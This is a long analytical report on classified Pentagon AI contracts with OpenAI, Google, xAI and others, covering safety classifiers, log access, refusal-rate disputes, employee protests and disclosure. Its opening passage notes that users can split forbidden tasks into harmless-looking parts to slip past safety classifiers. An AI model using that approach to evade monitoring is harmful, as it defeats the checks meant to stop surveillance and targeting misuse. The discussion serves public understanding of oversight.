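The classifier also has to detect violations from the text it receives. It would probably flag a request to follow everyone who attended a protest in Chicago. But suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones often appear together. The classifier may be unable to determine whether the phones belong to Americans, whether a court approved the collection, or whether the analyst is deliberately looking for Americans. If the model ranks ten vehicles as possible targets, the classifier can check the ranking but not whether an officer reviews it on another system before anyone fires. The contract's wording makes violations even harder to detect, because whether a request is allowed may depend on what Pentagon policy requires in that case.

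A classifier alert is therefore better evidence of a violation than the absence of alerts is of compliance. If there are no alerts, the Pentagon may have respected the red lines, but a user may also have split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, or the classifier may have missed a violation. To infer compliance from a lack of alerts, OpenAI would have to know how often its classifiers miss violations of each red line in realistic military material. It published no such figures with the agreement. The published terms support the claim that OpenAI can detect some violations, but not that it can verify there are none.

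### Who may read the log

A classifier can record the prompt, the model's answer, the user's account, the time, its own score and whether it blocked anything. OpenAI hasn't published which of these it keeps on the Pentagon's networks, for how long, or who controls the record. A log that copies a Secret prompt is also Secret and has to stay on a system approved for Secret material. A score alone may be harmless, but the Pentagon decides whether it can leave the network. OpenAI can send updates into the network more easily, since it can train a new classifier on unclassified examples.

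An OpenAI employee needs a clearance at the right level and a need-to-know to read the log. A researcher whose job under the contract is to check the classifiers has a good case for both. She also needs an account on the network, which the Pentagon has to approve, and the government can withdraw her clearance. OpenAI's verification is therefore independent only as long as the Pentagon cooperates. That is still more than Anthropic had, because someone from OpenAI may be able to read the log.

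OpenAI has not disclosed how many of its employees hold clearances or how many of those can read the logs. The department has nearly three million personnel, so if ten researchers had access, they could read only a tiny part of the traffic and would depend on the classifiers to choose which part.

OpenAI has also not explained what "in the loop" means. In discussions of weapons, the phrase usually means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. OpenAI's researchers can hardly be approving individual prompts. The company says they will "help improve systems over time," which suggests that they study how the models and safeguards perform and adjust them.

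Some of the people who represent OpenAI on national security used to work in government. Mulligan worked on President Obama's National Security Council staff. Caroline Zier, who leads the company's strategic initiatives on national security, was deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People with such careers have probably held clearances, which makes them easier to assign to a classified project. The researchers who know the most about how a classifier fails may have no such background, or may not be US citizens.

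### What a cleared researcher may tell her manager

Suppose a researcher with a clearance finds that a military unit has used the model to build files on Americans. Her manager, who has no clearance, runs the team that trains the classifiers. She can't tell him which unit it was, what data it used or what it was trying to do. Even the fact that an alarm went off may be classified if it would reveal that the unit was using the model for intelligence work.

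She could ask the Pentagon to approve an unclassified description of the technical problem, for example that the classifier performs badly on tables of locations. Her manager could then invent similar tables and retrain the classifier on them, fixing the fault without learning that someone had crossed a red line.

She can discuss the rest only with people who have a clearance and a need to know. They should include the senior manager responsible for the facility. OpenAI hasn't said publicly who that manager is, what cleared staff report internally, or whether their reports reach Altman. The published terms give the board's safety committee no part in this.

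### What OpenAI can do about a breach

OpenAI says of its Pentagon contract that "we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms." The termination clause isn't public. To use it, OpenAI would have to show that the Pentagon had broken the contract's limits. Those limits mostly repeat existing law and Pentagon policy, both of which the Pentagon's lawyers interpret. Rozenshtein raised the possibility that OpenAI and the Pentagon understand the contract differently. OpenAI's employees would notice if such a large contract ended, but the reason might be classified.

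OpenAI has milder options through its software. A classifier can block a request immediately, without anyone first deciding whether the Pentagon broke the contract. The company can then tighten the classifier or retrain the model. Altman told staff he hoped that good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them," according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026).

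Two later decisions have made these options less secure. Trump's June memorandum sets limits on blocking or modifying deployed systems. If the Pentagon applies those limits to classifiers, OpenAI may need the Pentagon's permission to block a new kind of Pentagon request. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic could also make it risky to train a model to refuse more requests. OpenAI is in a stronger position than Anthropic because, by its account, the Pentagon agreed that OpenAI would control the safety stack. No public dispute has tested whether that term would hold against a later presidential policy.

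The company could also raise a problem in the working group that the Pentagon said it would set up with AI companies and cloud providers. It could hold back newer models or withdraw its engineers, though without them it would know even less about what was happening. OpenAI hasn't published a procedure for any of these steps.

### Engineers in combatant commands and a redacted oversight section

The Intercept, a news organization that is also suing OpenAI over copyright, obtained more of the contract through a public records lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes an amendment dated 27 February, under which OpenAI places its engineers with the military to help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings including, but not limited to, combatant commands." Combatant commands run US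 military operations in a region or a field of warfare; Central Command, for example, covers the Middle East.

An engineer at Central Command during a war could learn a great deal about what officers ask the model. But as a helper, she would see only what the unit chose to show her, and it might well show her less if she had a reputation for reporting misuse. OpenAI lists its safety researchers separately from these engineers, perhaps for this reason, but it doesn't say whether the researchers also work on military sites.

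Under another clause, OpenAI may receive "appropriate briefings on DoD operational missions and threats" to guide its development work. The Pentagon therefore expected some people at the company to know about missions. Altman and his colleagues can learn about military use from these briefings without access to logs, but the briefings are a poor check on the Pentagon because it writes them and chooses what to include.

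The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight". It may well cover who reads the logs and what happens after an alarm, but the government blacked out all of its text. The redacted text isn't necessarily classified, because elsewhere in the contracts the government withheld descriptions both for military secrecy and to protect corporate confidentiality. If any of the section is only commercially sensitive for OpenAI, the company could agree to the release of that part, or at least propose showing it to its own staff.

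### The dispute over "mission models"

A document from the same lawsuit raises doubts about which models the Pentagon gets. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, a version of the contract numbered P00003 requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models," which it defines as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates." OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026.

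OpenAI denies accepting the definition. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI."

The Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon changed his position on P00003 twice. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. When it asked the attorney to confirm that P00003 was final, he said it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, he said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, then suggested that the document might be a draft, promised a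 full account and stopped replying. Days later the attorney said that P00003 "was not the final version of that document" and that the right one would follow, but he gave no date.

The 6 February signature is the best evidence against OpenAI, but it doesn't settle the matter. The signed page refers to a version number, and two drafts with different wording could have had the same number, which would fit OpenAI's account. Bliss spoke only of active contracts, so an earlier one could have contained the phrase, whereas Evans said that OpenAI had "never agreed" to it. The correct document would show who is right, but The Intercept had not received it when it published the story.

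The disputed phrase no longer appears in the contract version of 27 February, but the heading on mission models does, followed by text that the government blacked out completely. OpenAI said the next day that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. That statement and the phrase "minimal refusal" can both be true of a government version that has had safety training but refuses far less than ChatGPT does. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, read "minimal refusal" as probably meaning little or no safeguards. That reading goes further than the phrase, because a model that rarely refuses can still refuse the worst requests. To find out, an OpenAI employee would need to compare the refusal rates of the mission models and the public ones on the same prompts.

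### What Altman told the staff

Before deciding to join GenAI.mil, OpenAI's management deliberated for months over whether employees would accept military use of its models, Albergotti reported. Some employees favored the deal because they didn't want to give an advantage to Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's xAI.

The classified agreement came much faster. On 26 February, Altman told staff in a memo that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Axios obtained the memo and reported it in *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), Altman told a company meeting on the afternoon of 27 February that an agreement with the Pentagon might be emerging, and he announced it publicly a few hours later. Employees outside the negotiations had only those few hours to respond, and they had not read the contract.

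Altman met the staff again on 3 March, after several days of criticism. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise about where its technology worked, but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told them, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said an employee might think the strike on Iran was good and the invasion of Venezuela bad, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to an ABC News report in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*.

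Both reports rely on an unnamed person, but they agree closely. IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Confirms OpenAI Technology Deployment Inside Pentagon Systems* adds that OpenAI kept the right to design its own safety protocols, while operational decisions lay with Hegseth, the defense secretary. If so, a cleared researcher who sees officers planning a lawful strike that she considers wrong has no standing to object on OpenAI's behalf. She could object if the plan crossed a red line or the model was too unreliable for the job. Objections about reliability may be more useful in practice, since the Pentagon has said it wants to hear about such problems.

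Altman's remarks weaken one common argument for telling staff about military use, which is that employees need the facts to influence a decision. If the company has no say in the decision, they would mainly need the facts to decide whether to keep working there. Altman didn't, however, tell staff that they could know nothing about military use.

### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who joined OpenAI in November 2024 and led robotics and consumer hardware, announced on 7 March that she had resigned over the agreement. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got." She also complained that OpenAI had announced the deal before defining the guardrails (NPR and Reuters reports, carried by Michigan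 Public, 2026, and GDN Online). She said she had "deep respect" for Altman and the team.

OpenAI replied that the agreement created "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and made its red lines clear, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*. The company also promised to keep talking with employees and outside groups.

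Kalinowski objected to how OpenAI made the decision and to its published terms. She did not claim to know of any misuse. The surveillance language of 2 March was already public when she left. It doesn't fully meet her concern, because it limits deliberate surveillance but doesn't require a judge's approval. Her case shows that an employee can make a serious decision using only unclassified facts if she gets them in time, though most of her colleagues got them after Altman had made the agreement.

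OpenAI later came closer to the deliberation she had asked for. It brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help write principles, and employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships took part in listening sessions, according to NeuronFeed. When OpenAI published the principles on 8 July, it said they covered its existing work with the Pentagon. It restated the three red lines in short form, without the contract's exceptions for uses that law and policy allow.

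In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it believes in being clear and transparent about "how our technology can and cannot be used." This promise about rules would entitle an employee to ask which uses the contract forbids and why the published wording is narrower than the red lines, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to telling her what the cleared engineers and researchers have seen.

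## Google: a staff letter against classified work and a closed team for Israel

On 27 April 2026, several hundred Google employees wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They feared that the military would use Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in ways they could neither see nor stop. The next day, Google confirmed that it had signed a classified agreement. Before Google won a cloud contract in Israel in 2021, an internal report had similarly warned that the company would see very little of what its customer did. The plans for the contract also included a team of employees with security clearances who could not share what they learned with the rest of Google.

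### The letter to Pichai

More than 580 people initially signed the letter, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. They included over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, as well as senior researchers at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. About two-thirds agreed to be named, and the rest asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

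The signers knew that Google was negotiating with the Pentagon, but they had not seen a contract. They wrote that rejecting classified work was "the only way to guarantee that Google does not become associated with such harms" and that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them." Google had given up one Pentagon project, Maven, after a staff protest in 2018. It then promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but dropped that promise in February 2025.

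The signers also wanted Google to fully disclose its current Pentagon contracts and create a standing ethics board that included employees (Quartz, 2026). These requests received less attention than the call to refuse classified work. Management could have disclosed much of the contract information without breaking any secrecy law, since the terms of a classified contract are often unclassified.

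The case for refusal rests on four premises:

1. The Pentagon might use Gemini for serious harms, such as mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.
2. On a classified network, the signers would not know about it.
3. They would have no power to stop it.
4. Limits written into a contract would not solve either problem.

### What Google signed

The agreement extends an existing Pentagon contract, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. It lets the Pentagon connect its own software to Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose." Google is not building a special military model under it.

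The contract mentions both harms that worried the signers. Under the agreement, Google's system is not meant for, and "should not be used" for, mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including choosing targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control." "Should not" expresses a wish more than a duty, and experts told Nolan that the passage does not create an enforceable obligation for the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the phrase about human oversight applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the Pentagon could monitor Americans in bulk under human supervision without going against even that wish.

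IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that Google also has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The government can ask Google to adjust the model's safety settings and content filters. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thinks this obliges Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. He found no such clause in the published parts of OpenAI's contract, and he thought those parts gave at least some guarantee against domestic surveillance. But he cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small portion of the contract, and that other passages might undermine that guarantee.

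The clause on safety settings weakens Google's control, but if the Pentagon has to ask Google to loosen a filter, someone at Google learns which refusals hindered the Pentagon's work. Even if the details are classified, Google could ask the Pentagon to approve a statement for its staff, such as the number of filters Google had changed during the year.

### Whether refusal follows

Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can lawfully run purchased data on Americans through AI systems, so there is a risk of harm even if the Pentagon obeys the law. The danger from autonomous weapons is less immediate. The DeepMind researcher said that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on something like a drone, and he worried more about the precedent for future systems. The signers' argument was about whether they would ever find out if someone misused Gemini on a classified network, and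 they didn't claim that anyone had.

The letter's "our knowledge" could mean the signers' knowledge or Google's. If the signers meant their own, they were right about almost any classified contract, because the need-to-know rule would exclude nearly all of them even if Google kept a copy of every prompt. If they meant the company's, whether they were right depends on the arrangement. If OpenAI's account of its own monitoring is right, a supplier may be able to see some of how its models are used on a classified network.

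The Next Web says Google cannot see prompts or answers on an air-gapped network, but it bases this on how such networks work and cites no clause in the contract. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC more cautiously that Google "seems to have limited visibility" into how the Pentagon deploys its AI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*.

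The contract supports what the signers said about the power to stop a harmful use. Google accepted that it could not veto lawful decisions, and it has less control over its own safeguards than OpenAI claims to have. It could presumably still withhold a newer model or let the contract lapse, but only after the harm had happened and Google had learned of it.

The last premise is the weakest as a general claim. Harici reported that employees argued the limits under discussion were impossible to implement in practice. That seems right for the limits Google accepted, but the signers had not shown that every possible contract would fail. A contract could firmly prohibit some uses and let cleared Google staff inspect samples of the model's use, although inspectors would miss some violations and the Pentagon might well refuse the arrangement.

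Refusing classified work would not have given the signers a guarantee either. Pentagon personnel already used Gemini on unclassified systems. Three weeks before the deal, Google had also released Gemma 4 under an open license, and anyone with a copy can run it on a closed network without telling Google. The guarantee the signers wanted also covered only Google's part in any harm. After Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work. An employee who doesn't want to take part has a good reason to refuse even if another company will do the work, but she shouldn't expect her refusal to protect the people affected.

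### Management's reply

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded in an internal memo on 28 April. He wrote that the company had "proudly worked with defense departments", but he did not directly confirm the new contract (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). A representative of Google's public sector business confirmed it to the press the same day. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan in May that many colleagues still didn't know about the deal, because Google had never clearly told them that it was negotiating or had signed. Classification can't explain why Google didn't tell them, since the contract's existence was not a secret.

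Google publicly argues that AI companies should support national security. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was proud to be one of several AI and cloud providers doing so, and that it still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. When Google dropped its old promise on weapons in 2025, a blog post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then the head of DeepMind, cited a global competition for leadership in AI. Google also had a commercial reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, since its main rivals had accepted similar ones and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing them.

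The Pentagon also argues that commercial companies should not dictate how the military uses its tools during a war or while preparing for one. This is a serious point, since military commanders answer to an elected government and Google's engineers do not. But the argument is about who should make decisions, so someone can accept it and still think that Google's employees should know what the company has signed.

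Some employees tried to change the terms before Google signed. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner writes that experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal but nobody at Google acted on it, while senior managers insisted that Google would not sign. He resigned in June. In an essay for Transformer, he wrote that the deal "made zero binding concessions" to employees who had raised ethical concerns. This is one side's account of internal conversations, but the reported terms are consistent with it.

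Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who also signed the letter, said that management had mainly responded to such concerns by asking staff to trust it to sign good contracts.

### The drone contest that Google left

Two months earlier, Google had also withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would turn a commander's spoken orders, such as "left", into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. It had advanced in the contest before telling the government on 11 February that it was pulling out. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but according to The Next Web, Bloomberg reviewed records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

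The reviewers could assess the technology because the contest rules described what it was for, so they didn't need prompts, logs or clearances to see that it was a weapon. The classified agreement gave reviewers much less to judge, because "any lawful government purpose" could cover either translating a manual or choosing a target.

One withdrawal is weak evidence that Google's reviews work well, and resources may have been part of the reason for it. Employees also couldn't tell from the official explanation that an ethics review had taken place. Google could have told them, and so shown them what work the company considered unacceptable, without revealing any military secret.

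### What DeepMind's staff asked for through their unions

Staff at DeepMind's London offices have tried to gain influence through a union. Their campaign began in February 2025, after Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Recognition would require management to bargain with the union. They and a second union, Unite, gave Google ten working days to agree.

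They wanted Google to restore the promise, create an independent ethics oversight body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. One employee told WIRED, in *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals*, that the workers would probably also seek an end to the contract with the Israeli military and more openness about how customers will use Google's AI.

Google rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The talks failed to satisfy the unions, which applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites a WIRED report. A union official accused management of treating the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise." Google replied that it had acted in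 good faith and listened to employees on both sides. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put the number of employees the union would represent at 1,200.

Even a clear win might not make Google negotiate over the ethical demands. DeepMind's lawyers argue that staff can negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company accepts, according to employees who spoke to Steinhorn. British law partly supports that argument, because compulsory recognition covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the two sides agree to more. The unions would therefore have to persuade Google to accept an oversight body or a right to refuse, or pressure it with the threat of losing researchers it would struggle to replace.

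A right to refuse would also be hard to use. An engineer assigned to the drone contest would have known what she was refusing, but a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning does so for every customer and can't separate out the military part of her work. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, Liguori's job was to help electricity grids route power. She resigned in October because she objected to the company's military contracts as a whole. The right would do little for someone in her position unless it covered work on general models or came with information about their use.

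Independence would not be enough for an oversight body in London, because most of its members would probably not be US citizens and the clearance rules would keep nearly all classified uses from them. The body could still review draft contracts and changes to safety settings if they were unclassified.

Google says it has dedicated channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. But the contracts of some of its British researchers barred them from criticizing the company for life. Kirsch said he had objected to the clause in a formal disclosure in September, without result. After he and Liguori made it public, an executive told staff on 30 October that Google would not enforce it against people who leave, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Google removed the lifelong part for new hires but had not changed existing contracts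 by early November. British law voids such a term where it would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure, but criticism of a lawful military contract may not qualify as one.

### The Classified Team in Project Nimbus

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government, including its defense ministry. Google won its share in 2021. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) describes two internal reports, one from three months before the award and one from afterward. The first contained a warning that Google would have "very limited visibility" into how Israel used its software and could not restrict which services and information the government moved to the cloud.

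Both reports also provided for a Classified Team inside Google. The Intercept describes its members as Israeli nationals at the company who hold security clearances. The team would "receive information by [Israel] that cannot be shared with [Google]" (The Intercept supplied the bracketed names). Its members would also train with Israeli security agencies and take part in joint drills "tailored to specific threats." At the time, Google's cloud business did not offer this arrangement to any other country.

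The wording confirms that some Google employees were to learn things their employer could not, but not that they would learn how the army used Google's AI. Drills against specific threats suggest that much of the information was about attacks on the data centers, and a government might reasonably share such information only with cleared people. The reports also describe only plans, and Google declined to answer detailed questions about its view of Israel's use of the cloud. The team's size and the information it has received are not public.

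Even so, the arrangement is stricter than the American rules, which keep at least one senior manager informed. Under the Israeli plan, as quoted, only the team would have the information. A member who saw evidence of abuse might be unable to tell anyone at Google with the authority to act on it.

Nimbus also shows why the signers' focus on classified work was too narrow. According to the internal reports, Nimbus covers only unclassified work for the defense ministry and the security service Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, was to cover classified work. Google expected to see very little even of the unclassified work. According to a transcript that The Intercept (2024) obtained, Walker told staff that Nimbus was not designed for classified military information, which fits the internal reports. He also told them that everything on Google's public cloud fell under its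 terms of service and acceptable use policy. This is doubtful, because Israeli documents show that a confidential, amended policy governs the project instead of Google's normal terms.

### What Microsoft could learn about Unit 8200

Microsoft faced a similar problem in Israel in 2025, and it learned more than Google had expected to under Nimbus. That August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The outlets drew on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. Some of the intelligence sources said the recordings had helped the military prepare airstrikes. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said its reviews found no evidence that the military had used the company's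 technology to harm people in Gaza.

Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate the report. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees what the inquiry had found so far. The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open anything the Israeli defense ministry stored on Azure, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

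Microsoft could establish that the ministry had bought storage and AI services, and where the storage was. It could not listen to a recording or tell from its records whether officers had used a particular call to choose a target. Everyone depended on the reporters' intelligence sources for that. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had used sources that Microsoft had no access to.

Microsoft acted on the partial evidence. It disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry because Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians, but it continued its cybersecurity work in Israel. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data off Azure within days of the August article, so the cutoff did little to stop the surveillance.

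Google would find it harder to do the same under Nimbus. Leaked documents show that the contract forbids Google and Amazon from suspending or withdrawing Israel's access, according to an investigation excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. For work on the Pentagon's classified networks, Google's business records might show little beyond the amount it billed. But Smith sent his findings to all Microsoft employees without disclosing any of the customer's data, and Google's management could give its employees at least a similar account of a contract.

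## xAI and the later suppliers: agreements known through a records lawsuit

xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its Grok models on classified systems before OpenAI and Google reached their own deals, but it has published much less about the terms than OpenAI has. What outsiders know about its military work comes mostly from an unnamed official, a stock market filing and a lawsuit over government records. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight companies, SpaceX (xAI's owner) among them, and gave almost no terms for any of them.

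### Grok on classified systems

A Pentagon official confirmed the Grok agreement on 23 February 2026, four days before Anthropic's deadline to drop its red lines, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Until then, Claude had been the only model available on the military's most sensitive systems. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was resisting. xAI did not answer Axios' questions, so unless management told them more, its engineers had to rely on the official's account of their company's contract.

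xAI did disclose that it was planning a government version. In a press release quoted by The Blaze, it promised "government-optimized foundation models to support classified operational workloads." The word "optimized" could mean that the models are better at reading military documents, that they refuse less, or both. Outsiders also have little to compare such a version with. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher at the Cato Institute, told Reason that xAI had released "startlingly little documentation" on its values, whereas Anthropic at least publishes a constitution for its general-access models.

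SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had acquired xAI on 2 February, before the agreement. SpaceX has long done secret work, and in 2025 it flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the program that launches national security satellites, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). SpaceX must already have had cleared staff and procedures for classified contracts, which probably made it easier to assign people to Grok's classified work. But xAI's researchers also joined a company that was used to keeping parts of its business secret from most of its employees.

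The merger also makes the work harder to follow by name. The May announcement names SpaceX as the supplier. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil on 31 August, with "Starshield AI" as Grok's supplier. Starshield is SpaceX's line of military satellites, which can track targets and warn of missile launches. An employee who searched the Pentagon's announcements for "xAI" could miss both. The August addition covers sensitive but unclassified work, so employees can't learn anything from it about the classified agreement.

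### What SpaceX tells investors

SpaceX was preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, so it had to publish a prospectus. A prospectus is a more reliable source than a press release because investors can sue a company that misleads them in it. However, federal securities rules bar companies from including classified information in a prospectus.

SpaceX, including xAI and the social network X, reported revenue of about $18.7 billion for 2025, a fifth of it from US government agencies. In Washington Technology's view, the government's share would be higher without xAI and X. If so, Musk's AI and social media businesses depended less on the government than his rocket and satellite businesses did, and any income from Grok's military work was probably a small part of the total. Investors can use these figures to judge how much SpaceX depends on the government without knowing what any agency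 does with Grok.

SpaceX largely describes the risks of its AI products as those of a consumer business. In its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, the company warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could harm its reputation. It also mentions an Irish privacy inquiry and investigations into allegations that people used its AI to make sexualized images of children. These matters are serious and could cost shareholders money. A classified contract worth a few million dollars might make no difference to shareholders, even if it matters a great deal to an engineer who objects to helping choose targets.

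Some employees may read the prospectus as shareholders, because SpaceX reserved up to five percent of the offering for certain staff and other people its executives chose. Those employees would have little power to make the company disclose more, since Musk expected to hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the sale.

It is also hard to confirm from official sources what Musk himself may learn. The New York Times and its reporter Neil Bedi sued for a two-page government document listing any clearances he holds. In *New York Times Company v. United States Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency*, the agency defended its refusal by citing two exemptions that protect personal privacy, not by claiming that the list was classified.

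### Eight companies and a single list of uses

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Reflection. The Pentagon added Oracle hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes Reflection as a startup.

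The companies' technology would go onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which hold Secret and Top Secret information. Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* quotes the Pentagon as saying it would use the technology to "streamline data synthesis, elevate situational understanding, and augment warfighter decision-making." The Washington Times (2026) adds that the agreements cover "lawful operational use." These descriptions cover both an officer's request for a summary of supply reports and a request for advice on which building to strike first.

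WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) notes that officials did not disclose contract values, a timetable or which models would go onto the networks first. Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails."

The Pentagon gave one list of uses for all eight companies, although their businesses differ widely. Nvidia is best known for its chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle run cloud data centers that can host other companies' models. An Oracle engineer can't tell from the list whether her company supplies a model, runs someone else's, or both, and a Google engineer can't tell from it which cloud hosts Gemini.

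It is also unclear how the May agreements relate to earlier ones. xAI and OpenAI had signed in February, and Google in April. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that the Pentagon already had OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools for military scenarios, and that the new agreements extended them to everyday operations. If that is right, an OpenAI employee can't tell from the announcement whether the clauses her company published in February and March also govern the wider use.

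### The lawsuit for the contracts

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency doesn't hand them over. The requester doesn't need a security clearance or the company's permission. However, the agency may withhold some kinds of information, including classified information and confidential business information.

The Intercept sued the Pentagon for records with the help of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an organization whose lawyers argue that the public should know the constraints on the military's use of AI. The records request asked for final, signed contracts and excluded drafts. The government released more than 400 pages on the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, including later amendments. The Intercept published its account of the documents in September 2026.

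Many pages are heavily redacted. Later versions of the contracts list more items the companies must deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions on grounds of military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Only the government can lift the military secrecy redactions. A company has more influence over the confidentiality redactions, because agencies normally consult it before releasing information it gave them in confidence. An employee could therefore ask management which passages it wanted withheld.

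### What all four companies agreed to in 2025

The Pentagon wanted prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." All four contracts also provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon could give the companies data for testing models on military tasks, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on missions and threats. The companies would report how their models performed, predict how the technology would develop, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy.

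Company staff would sometimes brief the military about foreign actors, in both classified and unclassified settings. Google, for example, was to cover "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries." It would also lead seminars on deploying AI responsibly.

Engineers and policy experts from all four companies were to join tabletop exercises, in which participants play through an imagined crisis and discuss their decisions. The companies also agreed to forecast risks, including those from models that did not yet exist. The stated purpose was to avoid "strategic surprise." The Pentagon wanted early warning if, for example, the next generation of models might make a new kind of cyberattack possible.

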